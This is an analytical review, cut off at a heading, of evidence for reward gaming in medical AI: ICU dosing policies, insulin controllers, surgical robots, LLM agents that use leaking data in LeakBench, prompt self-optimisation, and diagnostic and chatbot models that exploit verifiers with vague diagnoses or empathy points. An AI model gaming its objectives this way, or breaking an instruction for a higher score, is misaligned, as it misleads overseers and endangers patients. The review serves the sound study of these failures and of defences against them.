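Researchers have trained software to choose drug doses, ventilator settings and the movements of surgical instruments, nearly always in simulators or on old patient records. The most direct claim that such a system gamed its reward comes from intensive care. Xu, Habib and colleagues (2026), in *MEDR*, describe policies that collected stability bonuses by "maintaining the patient in a safe but non-improving state". Their evidence is retrospective, and none of the policies was used to treat patients.

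Xu and colleagues built medR, a system that uses a language model to write reward functions. They compared its rewards on three tasks with the kind that researchers usually write by hand.

| Task | Source of records | Patients | What the policy chose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | MIMIC-IV | 7,501 | One of 25 combinations of intravenous fluid and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure |
| Mechanical ventilation | eICU | 2,168 | One of 18 combinations of air pressure, oxygen and breath volume |
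| Continuous dialysis | AmsterdamUMCdb | 857 | The flow rate |

One hand-written reward depended only on the outcome, giving +100 if the patient left intensive care alive and −100 if the patient died. Another gave points at every step for better physiology, such as a lower organ-failure score. A combined reward used both, and this is the one that Xu and colleagues say led to gaming.

### Did the policies hold patients steady?

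Xu and colleagues applied each reward function to the recorded patients and scored it on three correlations. *Survival* measures whether a high total reward went with a good outcome. *Confidence* measures whether the reward was lower when the latest test results were old. *Competence* measures whether the reward went with improving physiology at low doses. Combined rewards often scored best on survival but very poorly on competence, which the researchers interpret as reward hacking.

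However, doctors were treating the patients in those records. The correlations can show that a reward function gives higher rewards for keeping patients steady, which gives a policy a reason to do so, but not that a trained policy did it. The survival measure may also have favoured such reward functions. As printed, its formula gives credit for every step at which the organ-failure score stays close to its value on admission, so a patient loses credit for improving as well as for getting worse.

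To evaluate the policies, Xu and colleagues used weighted importance sampling, which reuses data from the recorded patients and gives more weight to those whose doctors acted as the new policy would have. The table shows the estimated value of each policy, where higher is better.

| Policy | Sepsis | Ventilation | Dialysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | −54.50 | −56.94 | −87.61 |
| Outcome reward | −45.34 | −31.06 | −34.95 |
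| Physiology reward | −13.12 | −24.97 | −38.97 |
| Combined reward | −17.73 | −24.30 | −35.57 |
| medR, using GPT-4 | −12.37 | −18.96 | −34.73 |

Xu and colleagues say the combined reward's low values for ventilation and dialysis prove that policies trained on it gamed it. medR has a clear lead for ventilation, but the two confidence intervals for dialysis are almost the same (−51.75 to −19.90 for the combined reward and −52.70 to −16.53 for medR). The combined reward also beat a second version of medR on dialysis, one that used a smaller language model.

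The policies' choices don't settle the question either. In patients who survived, medR's ventilation policy chose the doctors' exact settings 24% of the time, and the policy trained on the combined reward did so 21% of the time. Policies trained on hand-written rewards also tended to give higher doses than medR's, which suggests overtreating patients more than holding them back.

These values are estimates of what a policy would earn, and nobody has observed patients treated under it. Another language model, DeepSeek-R1, wrote the reward function that sets their scale. The estimates also become less reliable when a policy often disagrees with the doctors. Among survivors, the GPT-4 version of medR's sepsis policy chose the doctors' exact combination of doses about 28% of the time. If those matches were independent, it would match ten decisions in a row about three times in a million, so a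 few unusual patients could receive most of the weight in the estimate. Xu and colleagues call the estimator unbiased, but Riachi and colleagues explain that the weighted version accepts some bias in exchange for less variance.

In the dialysis task, every learned policy scored at least 46 points higher than the doctors, even those trained on rewards that Xu and colleagues consider flawed. The scale may therefore measure something other than good treatment. Xu and colleagues make a reasonable case that stability bonuses create a bad incentive, but it is still only an inference that the policies were influenced by it.

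### Paying for improvement

medR's answer to this incentive is to reward changes in the patient's condition instead of the condition itself:

reward = γΦ(s′, t + 1) − Φ(s, t) − λC(a)

Φ is a patient-state score based on measurements such as blood pressure, lactate and urine output. The current state is s and the next is s′. C(a) is a penalty for the dose, weighted by λ. The score also shrinks over time, which penalises delay. In Xu and colleagues' sample sepsis reward, it halves every 48 hours.

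Suppose the score runs from 0 to 1. A patient starts at 0.6, which counts as stable, and leaves intensive care on reaching 0.9. For simplicity, γ is 1 and treatment carries no penalty. The penalty for delay multiplies the score by 0.9 after one step, 0.8 after two and 0.7 after three.

| Patient's course | +1 for each stable step | Change in score | Change in score, with penalty for delay |
|---|---|---|---|
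| Stays at 0.6 for three steps | 3 | 0 | −0.18 |
| Stays at 0.6 for two steps, then reaches 0.9 and leaves | 3 | +0.30 | +0.03 |
| Reaches 0.9 in one step and leaves | 1 | +0.30 | +0.21 |

Under the stability bonus, the policy receives the least reward for the patient who recovers fastest, because the bonus stops when the patient leaves. Rewarding changes in the patient's score removes the incentive to wait, but treats early and late recovery as equal. With the penalty for delay, the patient who stays at 0.6 has adjusted scores of 0.60, 0.54, 0.48 and 0.42, so the policy loses 0.06 at every step. The policy gains 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.21 from the patient who recovers at once.

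The steps in between cancel out, as they did in Metoyer's grid worlds, and leave only the last adjusted score minus the first. A policy therefore can't collect more reward by letting a patient get worse and then better again.

The penalty for delay can encourage discharging patients too early. In this example, discharging the patient at 0.7 after one step earns 0.7 × 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.03, the same as waiting until the third step for a full recovery. With a slightly steeper penalty, the early discharge would earn more.

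The penalty for treatment also needs to be set carefully. In the published sepsis sample, the top dose of both treatments carries a penalty of 0.5 per hour, while each measurement contributes only between 0 and 1 to the score. Unless λ is small, the penalty for a few hours of heavy treatment could exceed the reward for recovery, which would favor a policy that undertreats.

This approach borrows from *potential-based reward shaping*, a method that Ng, Harada and Russell published in 1999. They proved that adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to an existing reward leaves the best policy unchanged, so designers can give a learner more frequent feedback without altering its goal. Xu and colleagues use the same expression, but they drop survival from the reward and make the change in Φ the goal, so the theorem doesn't protect against a Φ that measures health poorly. Their reward also wouldn't detect the pulsing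 heparin pump, because the blood-test readings would change no more than they would under a good steady infusion.

### The AI Clinician

The AI Clinician, which Komorowski and colleagues published in 2018, learned from intensive care records to recommend fluids and vasopressors for sepsis. According to Riachi and colleagues, its reward was +100 if the patient was alive after 90 days and −100 if not. Survival is much closer to the real goal than a blood-test reading is, and there are no intermediate rewards.

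Such a reward doesn't guarantee safe recommendations, though. The developers had retrospective evidence that the system was effective, but at first did only limited work on its safety.

Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), who include several of the system's developers, defined four hazardous decisions in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* and counted them in 984,269 data points from the records. The table shows how often doctors made each decision when a patient was at risk of it.

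| Hazardous decision | Doctors' rate |
|---|---|
| Little or no fluid and no vasopressors for low blood pressure | 53.7% of 29,089 |
| Maximum vasopressor dose despite high blood pressure | 2.5% of 118,869 |
| No fluid for low blood pressure with low pressure in the central veins | 53.8% of 661 |
| Maximum fluid for a patient with normal blood pressure who already had too much | 37.4% of 9,409 |

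Doctors were more likely to leave low blood pressure untreated in patients with less organ failure and lower lactate. Festor and colleagues suggest that the doctors may have tolerated low readings in people who were otherwise fairly well. Some of the decisions the study counts as hazardous may therefore have been reasonable.

The researchers retrained the system with a reward that included a 30-point penalty for each hazardous decision. They found the size of the penalty by trial and error. The results below are again retrospective, and they count recommendations instead of harm to patients.

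| Decision-maker | Hazardous decisions | Share of all decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 21,489 | 2.2% |
| Original AI Clinician | 20,079 | 2.0% |
| Retrained AI Clinician | 18,929 | 1.9% |

The retrained version made about 6% fewer hazardous recommendations than the original and 12% fewer than the doctors. It also recommended low doses of vasopressors more often, which Festor and colleagues explain as a correction for untreated low blood pressure. But a policy that was gaming the penalty might look similar. The first hazard applies only when the patient gets no vasopressor, so even a token dose avoids the 30-point penalty. The counts don't show whether the extra doses were large enough to help.

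Festor and colleagues also estimated the value of each policy. The original system scored 99.5, the retrained one 90 and the doctors 0. If survival earned +100 and death −100, as in the original reward, 99.5 would mean that almost nobody died. Better dosing of two treatments could hardly achieve that, so the score probably reflects the estimation method more than the quality of the system.

Sepsis research has remained largely offline since then. *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment* (2026) also evaluates its policy on hospital records rather than live patients.

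### Mistakes that look like gaming

A policy that undertreats patients but still gets a high score may have gamed its reward, learned something false from the records, or had its value overestimated in the evaluation. Running the policy would show whether it had gamed its reward, because it would then earn the high reward predicted for it while its patients did badly. If it had learned something false from the records, its reward would be low too.

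Riachi and colleagues describe a case of the second kind. Raghu and colleagues (2017) trained sepsis policies with a reward that penalised high organ-failure scores and any rise in them. The policies recommended less aggressive treatment for the sickest patients. Raghu and colleagues attributed this to the small number of severe cases in the data. Gottesman and colleagues pointed out that doctors had treated those cases aggressively and that the patients' high scores had still lowered the reward. The records contained no similar patients left untreated, so the policies couldn't learn that withholding treatment was worse. The severity of the illness affected both the treatment and the outcome, a problem known as *confounding*.

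The same error can produce a policy that resembles the test-avoiding agent Riachi and colleagues imagined. Cheng and colleagues (2019) trained a policy to order blood tests for patients with sepsis or kidney failure, and one part of its reward penalised rises in the organ-failure score. Ordering a test doesn't directly change that score, but doctors may test their sickest patients more often, which can make frequent testing look harmful in the records. A policy may then learn to order fewer tests without trying to hide anything.

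In their evaluation, a policy that ordered each test at random with a probability of 1% also appeared to gain more information than the doctors, even though the doctors ordered tests more often. Riachi and colleagues suspect that a poor model of the doctors' behaviour caused this. Because doctors order no test at most moments, such a model can learn that a test is always unlikely, which distorts the weights in the calculation.

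Perera, Habib and colleagues (2025) raise the same doubt more generally in *Beyond Prediction*, a review of 246 articles that shares several authors with the medR study. They ask whether a policy that outperforms current practice in a retrospective test makes better decisions or only imitates flawed historical data in a complicated way.

### Ending the episode early

Simulators avoid this kind of confounding because researchers can run a policy and see what happens to a virtual patient. Fox, Lee and colleagues (2020) trained insulin controllers for 30 virtual patients with type 1 diabetes in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control*. The reward was the negative of a risk score, which is 25 when glucose is 70 or 280 mg/dl and lower in between. The reward was never positive, so no five-minute step could raise the total.

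This gives the controller an incentive to kill the virtual patient. The episode ends when glucose falls below 10 or rises above 1,000 mg/dl, and the controller can do best by reaching one of those levels quickly to limit its losses.

To remove the incentive, Fox and colleagues subtracted 100,000 points whenever an episode ended this way. Holding a patient at 280 mg/dl forever would lose only 2,500 points at their discount factor of 0.99. In a test on six patients, the penalty reduced catastrophic failures, in which glucose fell below 5 mg/dl, from 4.2% to 0.2% of runs.

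We would expect this improvement if controllers had been exploiting the reward, but Fox and colleagues don't report finding one that had learned to end episodes on purpose. Unstable training could also have caused the failures. Even with the penalty, almost half of the test runs ended in catastrophe when the researchers used the last version of each controller. They normally discarded versions that let glucose fall below 30 mg/dl during validation, which would also have removed any controller that had fully learned the exploit. Their results show that the incentive existed and that a heavy penalty helped, but not which failures came from gaming.

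When Fox and colleagues adapted a trained controller to a new patient, they dropped the penalty and instead added 100 points to every reward. Each additional step then increased the total unless the risk score went above 100, so the controller was rewarded for keeping the patient alive. The reward still didn't penalize insulin use, and they warn that this could lead to excessive use. Laidlaw and colleagues' insulin controller had the opposite fault, since it learned to save insulin in ways that harmed the patient.

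Later simulation studies also penalise early endings. In *An Improved Strategy for Blood Glucose Control Using Multi-Step Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the controller loses 100 points if glucose leaves the range of 70 to 200 mg/dl, which ends the episode, and 1 point for certain less serious errors. If we ignore discounting, a controller that would otherwise lose 1 point at each of more than 100 remaining steps would still score higher by ending the episode.

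*Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) avoids this weakness by making the penalty proportional to the number of steps left. Its reward also includes a bonus for good glucose levels, but only at steps when the patient takes no insulin, food or exercise. A separate penalty for inaction when glucose is high is meant to stop the agent from doing nothing when treatment is necessary. *GUIDE* (2026), which suggests actions to people with diabetes, puts upper and lower limits on the behavioural parts of its reward to prevent exploitation. These precautions are weak evidence that anyone has observed reward gaming.

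Quite large tests can also miss rare exploits. In one of Fox and colleagues' experiments, the controllers failed catastrophically in 20 of 9,000 ten-day runs, but a smaller test on more than 12 years of simulated data found no failures.

### Surgical instruments

Shahid, Fatima and colleagues (2026) review 220 studies in *Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics* and warn that surgical robots may exploit their rewards. They illustrate this with a robot that vibrates its tool to shorten its measured path, but they don't describe an experiment in which this happened.

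It is also unclear how the trick would work, since vibrating a tool makes it travel further. The system may record the tool's position too rarely to capture the extra movement. The robot would then be exploiting the gaps between measurements, much as the heparin pump exploits the hours between blood tests.

Surgical robots do fail for reasons other than reward gaming. *Adaptive Control of the Redundant Axis of a Surgical Robot* describes how Thananjeyan and colleagues trained a program to cut soft tissue in a simulator. When they ran it on real material, differences from the simulator occasionally led to tangling and unwanted deformation. The program gained no reward from these failures.

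Shahid and colleagues found no report of a reinforcement learning system operating autonomously inside a living person. Any reward gaming in this field has therefore not yet affected patients through autonomous surgery by such systems. Fewer than 3% of the applied studies reported explicit safety constraints, formal verification or evaluation designed to meet regulations.

### How many cases are there?

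Of the six cases below, researchers have demonstrated one and have indirect evidence for two. The other three are conjectures. The six exclude the sepsis and blood-test policies trained on records, because confounding or faulty evaluation explains them at least as well as reward gaming does. None of the evidence comes from a clinical trial.

| Possible case of gaming | Type of evidence | Status |
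|---|---|---|
| Insulin controller that saves insulin at the patient's expense | Simulation | Demonstrated, in a setup tuned to produce hacking |
| Policies that collect stability bonuses in intensive care | Retrospective analysis | Inferred from offline scores |
| Insulin controllers that end episodes early | Simulation | Incentive identified, deliberate exploitation not shown |
| Heparin pulses before blood tests | Hypothetical scenario | Conjectured |
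| Avoiding tests that might bring bad news | Hypothetical scenario | Conjectured |
| Tool vibration that shortens a surgical robot's measured path | Example without an experiment | Conjectured |

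## Do medical language models and clinical modelling agents game their scores?

Hospitals use risk models to identify patients who may need closer attention, and language models can now build these risk models with little supervision. Given patient records and a score to maximise, an agent writes the code, chooses which data to use and returns a finished model. *LeakBench* (Bao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested what such agents do when using good data would lower their score, and found that most chose the higher score.

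They looked for *prediction-time leakage*, which means using information that would not yet exist when the model makes its prediction. Suppose a hospital wants to estimate, as each patient arrives, the patient's risk of dying there. Its old records show how long each past patient stayed, which helps distinguish those who died from those who survived. But nobody knows on the day of admission how long a patient will stay, so a model that relies on length of stay does well on old records and cannot work on new patients.

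### What the agents chose

For the main test, Bao and colleagues generated synthetic patients with records like the front page of a Chinese hospital file. Three of the columns leaked: length of stay, procedures, and complications that arose after admission. Each agent explored the data in Python and then committed to a set of columns.

In the unconstrained condition, the agent was instructed to maximise AUROC, the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived. The agent was not told when the prediction would take place. In the constrained condition, it was instructed to predict at admission and use nothing recorded later. The table shows how many runs used at least one leaking column.

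| Agent | Date of runs | Unconstrained | Told to use admission-time data only |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | August 2026 | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| GPT-4o | August 2026 | 10 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | September 2026 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September 2026 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

Ten runs give only a rough estimate of these rates. An agent with a true leakage rate of 69% would still leak in all ten runs about 2.5% of the time (0.69¹⁰ ≈ 0.025), which is the usual cut-off for one end of a 95% confidence interval. Ten leaks in ten runs are therefore compatible with a true rate as low as 69%, and by the same calculation, no leaks in ten runs are compatible with a rate as high as 31%. These ranges don't overlap, so the instruction clearly changed what both September agents did. It may not have eliminated the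 leakage, since an agent that still leaked in one run out of five would have no leaks in ten runs about 11% of the time.

The Claude result is even less certain, because three clean runs are compatible with a true leakage rate of up to 71%. In those runs, the model confirmed that the leaking columns raised AUROC, then left them out on the grounds that they would not be available at admission. An earlier Claude model leaked in all four unconstrained runs, but Bao and colleagues gave it the task in a different form, so the two results don't show that Claude improved.

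They are similarly cautious about the change between August and September, because the models, the companies' interfaces and the test software had all changed, and the full transcripts of the August runs are not available. They also ran DeepSeek twice in September. In the first batch, 7 of the 10 unconstrained answers were unreadable, so they raised the limit on the agent's working steps from five to eight for the second batch and used that batch as their main result. They made that choice after seeing the first batch, but the first batch showed the same pattern. All three of its readable unconstrained answers leaked, and none of its eight readable constrained answers did.

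### An incomplete objective or a broken instruction?

Bao and colleagues see a different fault in each condition. An unconstrained agent that uses length of stay has followed its instructions. The objective was incomplete, because the person who wrote it wanted a model that works at admission but asked only for a high AUROC. An agent that uses length of stay after being explicitly told not to has broken an instruction, which is closer to what people usually mean by gaming. The fully recorded September runs provide evidence only of the incomplete objective. The evidence of broken instructions comes from August and is weaker because nobody can check the transcripts.

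Either way, the agents had legitimate access to the data and the scoring worked as designed, so this is gaming rather than tampering in Everitt and colleagues' terms. The score was a goal in the agents' instructions, but they were not trained on it, so these runs don't show whether the models pursue the reward used in their training.

A simple forward selection program with no language model makes the same choice. It starts with no columns, adds whichever one improves the score most, and repeats until no addition helps. It picked all three leaking columns in all 10 runs. The program has no medical knowledge, so its selection of leaking columns must result from the objective and the data.

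Bao and colleagues found the same problem when they repeated the experiment with AUPRC, which depends more heavily on whether the patients a model ranks as high-risk actually die. Forward selection again added every leaking column in all ten runs, and the first one entered after 2.6 steps on average, compared with 2.8 under AUROC.

AUPRC shows the effect of leakage more clearly than AUROC. On MIMIC-IV, a public database of real hospital admissions, leakage raised AUPRC by 0.38 but AUROC by only 0.07. A reviewer might well attribute the smaller gain to good engineering.

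Unlike forward selection, the language models have some knowledge of what the columns mean. Bao and colleagues tested this by renaming the columns for Qwen2.5-14B, a small model they ran locally. With the original names, it leaked in three of five runs. When the names were meaningless codes or falsely suggested admission-time data, it leaked in all five runs that produced a usable answer. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that a clear name like "length of stay" sometimes helps a model recognise a column it should avoid. Forward selection, which ignores names, behaved identically under all three schemes.

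Bao and colleagues gave the commercial models only synthetic patient data, because they did not send real records to outside companies. They ran Qwen2.5-14B once on real data from 12 Chinese hospitals. It chose leaking columns and reached an AUPRC of 0.28, which fell to 0.14 without them. It dropped those columns when told to predict at admission.

### Checking where the data came from

One defence is a list of forbidden column names, which caught the leak in 10 of 10 runs with the original names but in none after the renaming. An agent can also defeat the list unintentionally by combining length of stay with other data into a new column called "risk score".

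Bao and colleagues instead check *provenance*, the record of where each piece of data came from. Every original column gets a label A, which is 1 if the information exists by the time of the prediction and 0 if it doesn't. A column that the agent builds from others takes the lowest label among its sources:

A(new column) = min(A(source 1), A(source 2), …)

A risk score built from age (A = 1) and length of stay (A = 0) gets min(1, 0) = 0, so the check rejects it regardless of its name. The check also rejects any new column whose sources the agent has not declared.

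The check made no errors on 90 test submissions, including ones with disguised names and combined columns. When Bao and colleagues deliberately made it miss 20% of the leaks, 60% of the repaired models still contained one. With three leaking columns, the chance of missing at least one is 1 − 0.8³, or 49%, which is roughly consistent with the 60% observed in only ten runs.

Its main weakness is that it relies on what the agent declares, so an agent that falsely named only clean sources would pass. When agents write their own code, the software can take the sources from the code that ran, which makes a false declaration harder. But the software doesn't catch leakage while the agent prepares the data, for example when the agent rescales a measurement using figures from the whole group of patients.

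A simple, fixed program removed the leak in all ten runs by deleting the flagged columns and refitting the model. AUPRC fell from 0.466 to 0.277, but the model could never have achieved the higher figure on new patients. The language model also removed every leak in the August runs when it received the check's findings and revised its own work, but Bao and colleagues acknowledge that its help was unnecessary on this task.

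Merely warning the agents of an audit was less reliable. When the agents were also told that a checker would look for leakage, GPT-4o stopped leaking, but DeepSeek V3 still leaked in 5 of 10 runs.

No independent expert has yet confirmed that the check enforces the right rules. Bao and colleagues assigned the availability labels for the real hospital data themselves, and some of those labels involve judgement. In their MIMIC-IV task, for example, the prediction takes place 24 hours after admission, and laboratory results from 6 hours before admission onwards count as available. The check's perfect score on 90 submissions shows that it applies their rules correctly, but clinicians might still disagree with the rules. An ongoing study will ask clinicians and statisticians to judge 22 submissions without seeing the check's results.

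### High accuracy with no cases found

Another kind of agent rewrites its own instructions to improve its results. *Optimization Instability in Autonomous Agentic Workflows for Clinical Symptom Detection* (Cagan, Fard and colleagues, 2026) studied one called Pythia at Massachusetts General Hospital. Pythia checks whether clinical notes mention a symptom, then examines its mistakes, rewrites its prompt and tries again.

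The researchers gave Pythia 400 notes that clinicians had labelled, half for development and half for validation, and let it run for seven rounds. The hardest symptom was the "brain fog" of long COVID, which appeared in only 3% of notes. In rounds 3 and 6, Pythia found none of the brain fog cases in the validation notes, yet its accuracy was between 95% and 97%.

Three per cent of 200 notes is six, so a prompt that answers "no" to every note is right on 194 of them, or 97%. Another prompt can beat that accuracy only if it has more true positives than false positives.

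The study doesn't support the claim that Pythia learned to score well by ignoring rare patients. That claim comes from Massachusetts General Hospital's *Optimization Instability in Autonomous Agents* (2026), the research group's own summary of the work, which describes Pythia as discovering that it could raise its scores by becoming more conservative. Pythia's targets were *sensitivity*, the share of true cases it finds, and *specificity*, the share of symptom-free notes it correctly clears, not accuracy. When both fell short, it worked on sensitivity first. A prompt that finds nobody has a sensitivity of zero, so rounds 3 and 6 were failures by Pythia's own measures.

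Cagan and colleagues attribute the collapse to overcorrection. Pythia tightened its prompt to reduce false alarms, lost the true cases, loosened the prompt to recover them, and then tightened it again. With six true cases, gaining or losing one changes sensitivity by 17 percentage points, so small changes in wording could have large effects.

They then tried two remedies. A "guiding agent" monitored the rounds and redirected Pythia whenever the results stopped improving. A "selector agent" waited until all seven rounds had finished, then picked the round with the best results on the development notes. The table uses F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines sensitivity with the share of positive answers that are correct. A prompt that finds no cases scores 0.

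| Symptom | Share of notes | Round 1, validation | Round 7, validation | Guiding agent, development | Guiding agent, validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain fog | 3% | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.47 | 0.00 |
| Chest pain | 12% | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.64 |
| Shortness of breath | 23% | 0.75 | 0.41 | 0.70 | 0.75 |

The brain fog result with the guiding agent is the closest the study comes to gaming. Extra pressure produced the best score on the notes Pythia had access to, but no detections on the notes it didn't. This is *overfitting*, which resembles reward hacking but is caused here by a sample too small to represent the goal.

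The selector agent avoided the collapse by picking round 1 for all three symptoms, which discarded all of Pythia's later attempts to improve itself. It also missed a better brain fog prompt from round 2, which scored 0.44 on the validation notes. Cagan and colleagues conclude that choosing a prompt afterwards is safer than steering the process as it runs. Because the evidence covers only three symptoms and one hospital's notes, this is little more than a reasonable suggestion.

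If someone had told Pythia to maximise accuracy, the prompt that detects no cases would have been close to the best available, and the result would have been a clear case of gaming.

### Vague diagnoses and rare diseases

Reinforcement learning updates a medical language model based on its score, so the model can learn to repeat an exploit that earns reward. *Reinforcement Learning for Evidence-Seeking Diagnostic Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Hua, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes two such exploits in a model that diagnoses disease from tissue samples.

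Their model reads a patient's history and a description of what the pathologist saw under the microscope. It lists possible diagnoses in order of likelihood and requests further tests, then gives a final answer once it has the results. A larger language model, the *verifier*, decides whether any diagnosis on the list matches the correct one. If the correct diagnosis is in position i on a list of n, the model earns

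e^(−i/τ) / (e^(−1/τ) + e^(−2/τ) + … + e^(−n/τ))

and it earns nothing if the diagnosis is missing. A well-chosen set of tests adds 0.1. The setting τ controls how steeply the reward falls down the list, and Hua and colleagues used 0.8 for the opening list. A correct diagnosis on its own then earns 1. On a list of three, it earns 0.73 in first place, 0.21 in second and 0.06 in third. The formula therefore favours short lists with the right answer at the top.

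One exploit was to give diagnoses so broad that they matched many diseases, because the verifier tended to accept them. An answer such as "malignant tumour" might be true, but it would not tell a doctor how to treat the patient.

The other habit was to append rare diseases to every case. Hua and colleagues trace it to unusual cases in the training data, and they mention that some of the diagnoses were impossible for the patient's sex. The formula penalizes such additions only slightly, since adding a fourth disease to a list of three lowers the reward for a correct first choice from 0.73 to 0.72.

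Extra diagnoses earn almost nothing, since a correct one in fourth place earns only about 0.02. Adding a disease to the end of the list raises the expected reward only if its chance of being right is greater than the expected reward of the list without it. An unlikely disease therefore raises the expected reward when the model has almost no idea what is wrong, and lowers it slightly otherwise. The model may have learned to add unlikely diseases from the few cases where doing so helped, while the reduction in reward in other cases was too small to make it stop, but this is a guess.

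Hua and colleagues responded with a penalty of 0.3 and two new instructions for the verifier. The verifier now checks for conflicts with the correct diagnosis or with basic medical knowledge, which should catch the impossible diseases. It also compares each answer with the wrong diagnoses that doctors had considered in the original case, because an answer that matches most of them is too vague to be useful.

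The second check needs a list of those wrong diagnoses, and only 384 of the 959 training cases (40%) had one. If the check caught every vague answer in those cases and the verifier accepted every vague answer in the rest, a single vague diagnosis would still earn 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.48 on average. An honest single guess would have to be right about half the time to earn as much. The conflict check may catch some vague answers in the other cases, so the true incentive to be vague is probably weaker.

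The main results compare the finished 7-billion-parameter model with larger ones, so they can't show how much of its performance comes from the penalty. The researchers sensibly used three language models from outside the training process as judges, and a human expert assessed 50 cases. This would have made it harder for a model to score well if it had merely learned what its own verifier rewarded.

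### Paying a model for its bedside manner

The reward for a medical chatbot often has to cover how it talks to patients as well as what it concludes. Lai, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *DOCTOR-R1*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model to interview simulated patients. After every turn, another language model scored it from −5 to +5 on eight qualities. Safety, reasoning and medical accuracy each had a weight of 1; information gathering had 0.8; completeness and faithfulness to expert standards had 0.7 each; and empathy and humility had 0.5 each. The weighted total was divided by its maximum to give a reward between −1 and 1. At the end of the conversation, the model also earned 1 for a correct diagnosis or 0.5 for a partly correct one.

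Under a plain weighted total, a reply with the worst possible safety score and perfect marks for everything else would have earned about 0.68. The weights add up to 6.2, so the calculation is (5.2 × 5 − 5)/(6.2 × 5). Lai and colleagues prevented this with a veto that sets the whole reward for a turn to −1 if the safety score is negative, and to −0.75 if the reasoning or accuracy score is negative.

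They trained versions of the model without parts of the reward to see what each part did.

| Version | Replies with a negative safety score | Emergency referrals | Communication | Empathy (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full reward | 0.8% | 54.44 | 47.16 | 4.39 |
| No veto | 1.8% | 52.72 | 46.86 | 4.19 |
| No reward for empathy or humility | 1.0% | 54.31 | 39.40 | 3.88 |

Removing the veto more than doubled the rate of unsafe replies, but the counts were small. If the model gave one reply to each of the 500 test cases, the rates correspond to 4 unsafe replies with the veto and 9 without it. The safety scores also came from Lai and colleagues' own evaluator, and the model had been trained to score well with that kind of evaluator. The figures for emergency referrals and communication come from HealthBench, a set of medical conversations from OpenAI, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. The veto's effect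 on emergency referrals there was less than two points.

The veto does not stop a model from collecting easy points for empathy. A kind sentence can earn up to 0.5/6.2, or 0.08, per turn, and conversations in training could last ten turns. If the rewards simply add up, perfect empathy throughout is worth 0.81, compared with 1 point for a correct diagnosis. Asking a good question is worth more per turn but requires some medical skill, whereas reassurance is easy to produce and repeat.

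On balance, Doctor-R1's scores look more like an uneven improvement than reward gaming. Its empathy score on MAQuE, another test with simulated patients, rose from 43.2 before training to 93.8 afterwards. The share of relevant information that its questions covered rose only from 33.5 to 38.5, below GPT-4.1's 46.0. We would expect this pattern if the model had mostly learned to sound kind. However, its diagnostic accuracy also rose, from 49% to 60%, which a kinder tone alone could not explain. Five people without medical training also compared its conversations with those of four other models. They preferred Doctor-R1 for empathy, clarity and coherence, which was defined to include avoiding unnecessary repeated questions.

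The evaluator is probably the weakest part of the design. It was a version of Qwen3-8B, the model that Lai and colleagues also used to play the patient and as the starting point for the doctor. They report that its rankings correlated with those of human experts at just above 0.24, where 1 is perfect agreement. They describe this as moderately high, but most statisticians would call it weak. A model trained against this evaluator has ample opportunity to earn scores that doctors would not give.

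### Agreeing with a patient who is wrong

A reward for empathy could also encourage *sycophancy*, telling people what they want to hear rather than the truth. A patient with a cold might insist on antibiotics, and agreeing would be the warmest reply in the short term. Denison and colleagues trained models on a series of exploits that began with sycophancy, which is a reason to take its connection to reward gaming seriously.

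Doctor-R1's reward partly protects against this. The evaluator awards the points, not the simulated patient, so pleasing the patient earns nothing unless the evaluator also scores the response well. Agreeing with a false medical claim should trigger the penalty for inaccuracy, but only if the evaluator detects that the claim is false.

To find out whether the training reward causes medical sycophancy, researchers would have to train the same model with and without the suspect part of the reward, then test both versions with patients who are confidently mistaken. Lai and colleagues did the training part when they removed the rewards for empathy and humility, but they compared the two versions on safety, emergency referrals, communication and empathy, none of which directly measures how often a model gives in to a patient who is wrong. Removing both rewards at once would also make it hard to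 tell which one was responsible, because a reward for humility might lead a model to back down when challenged, and a reward for empathy might lead it to say what the patient wants to hear.

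## How often do AI systems in general use game their objectives?

To measure how often AI systems game their objectives, researchers need a definition of gaming, a count of cases, and a count of the occasions when gaming could have occurred. Published rates range from 0% to more than half of all runs, and much of that spread comes from differences in how researchers define gaming and count cases and occasions.

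The rate of gaming depends heavily on whether tests or days are counted. If the heparin pump gives a pulse before one of each day's four blood tests and doses properly before the other three, it games 25% of the tests, but gaming occurs on 100% of the days.

*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a review of how AI safety tests go wrong, says that a defensible report of reward hacking should state the unit, the number of independent runs, the rule for judging a case, and whether the system could inspect the tests or the scoring code. It should also state whether the behaviour continues after someone closes the loophole. If it does, the system may just be confused, as GPT-5-mini probably was in the boat race.

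A rate also depends on where researchers measure it. During training, the rate changes as successful exploits earn reward and developers repair the loopholes they notice. In a test with a planted loophole, every run is an opportunity. An ordinary capability test has loopholes only by accident, and nobody knows how many. For real use, we would need to know two things:

rate in use = share of tasks with a loophole × share of those loopholes that the system exploits

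If 2% of users' tasks contain a loophole and a system exploits half of them, it games 1% of its tasks. A test with planted loopholes can estimate only the share of loopholes the system exploits.

### Why lists of examples give no rate

Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at DeepMind, has kept a public list of examples of "specification gaming" since 2018. Specification gaming occurs when a system satisfies the literal wording of its objective without achieving what its designers intended. Researchers often cite the list as evidence that the problem is general.

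The list is good evidence that gaming happens, because one well-documented case is enough to show that. It also shows how varied the exploits are, which helps people design tests. But it can't show how often gaming happens, because people submit surprising failures and not the runs in which a system worked as intended. Sixty entries could come from a hundred runs or a hundred million, and the list could grow because of more gaming, more AI systems or more people looking.

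### Tests with a planted loophole

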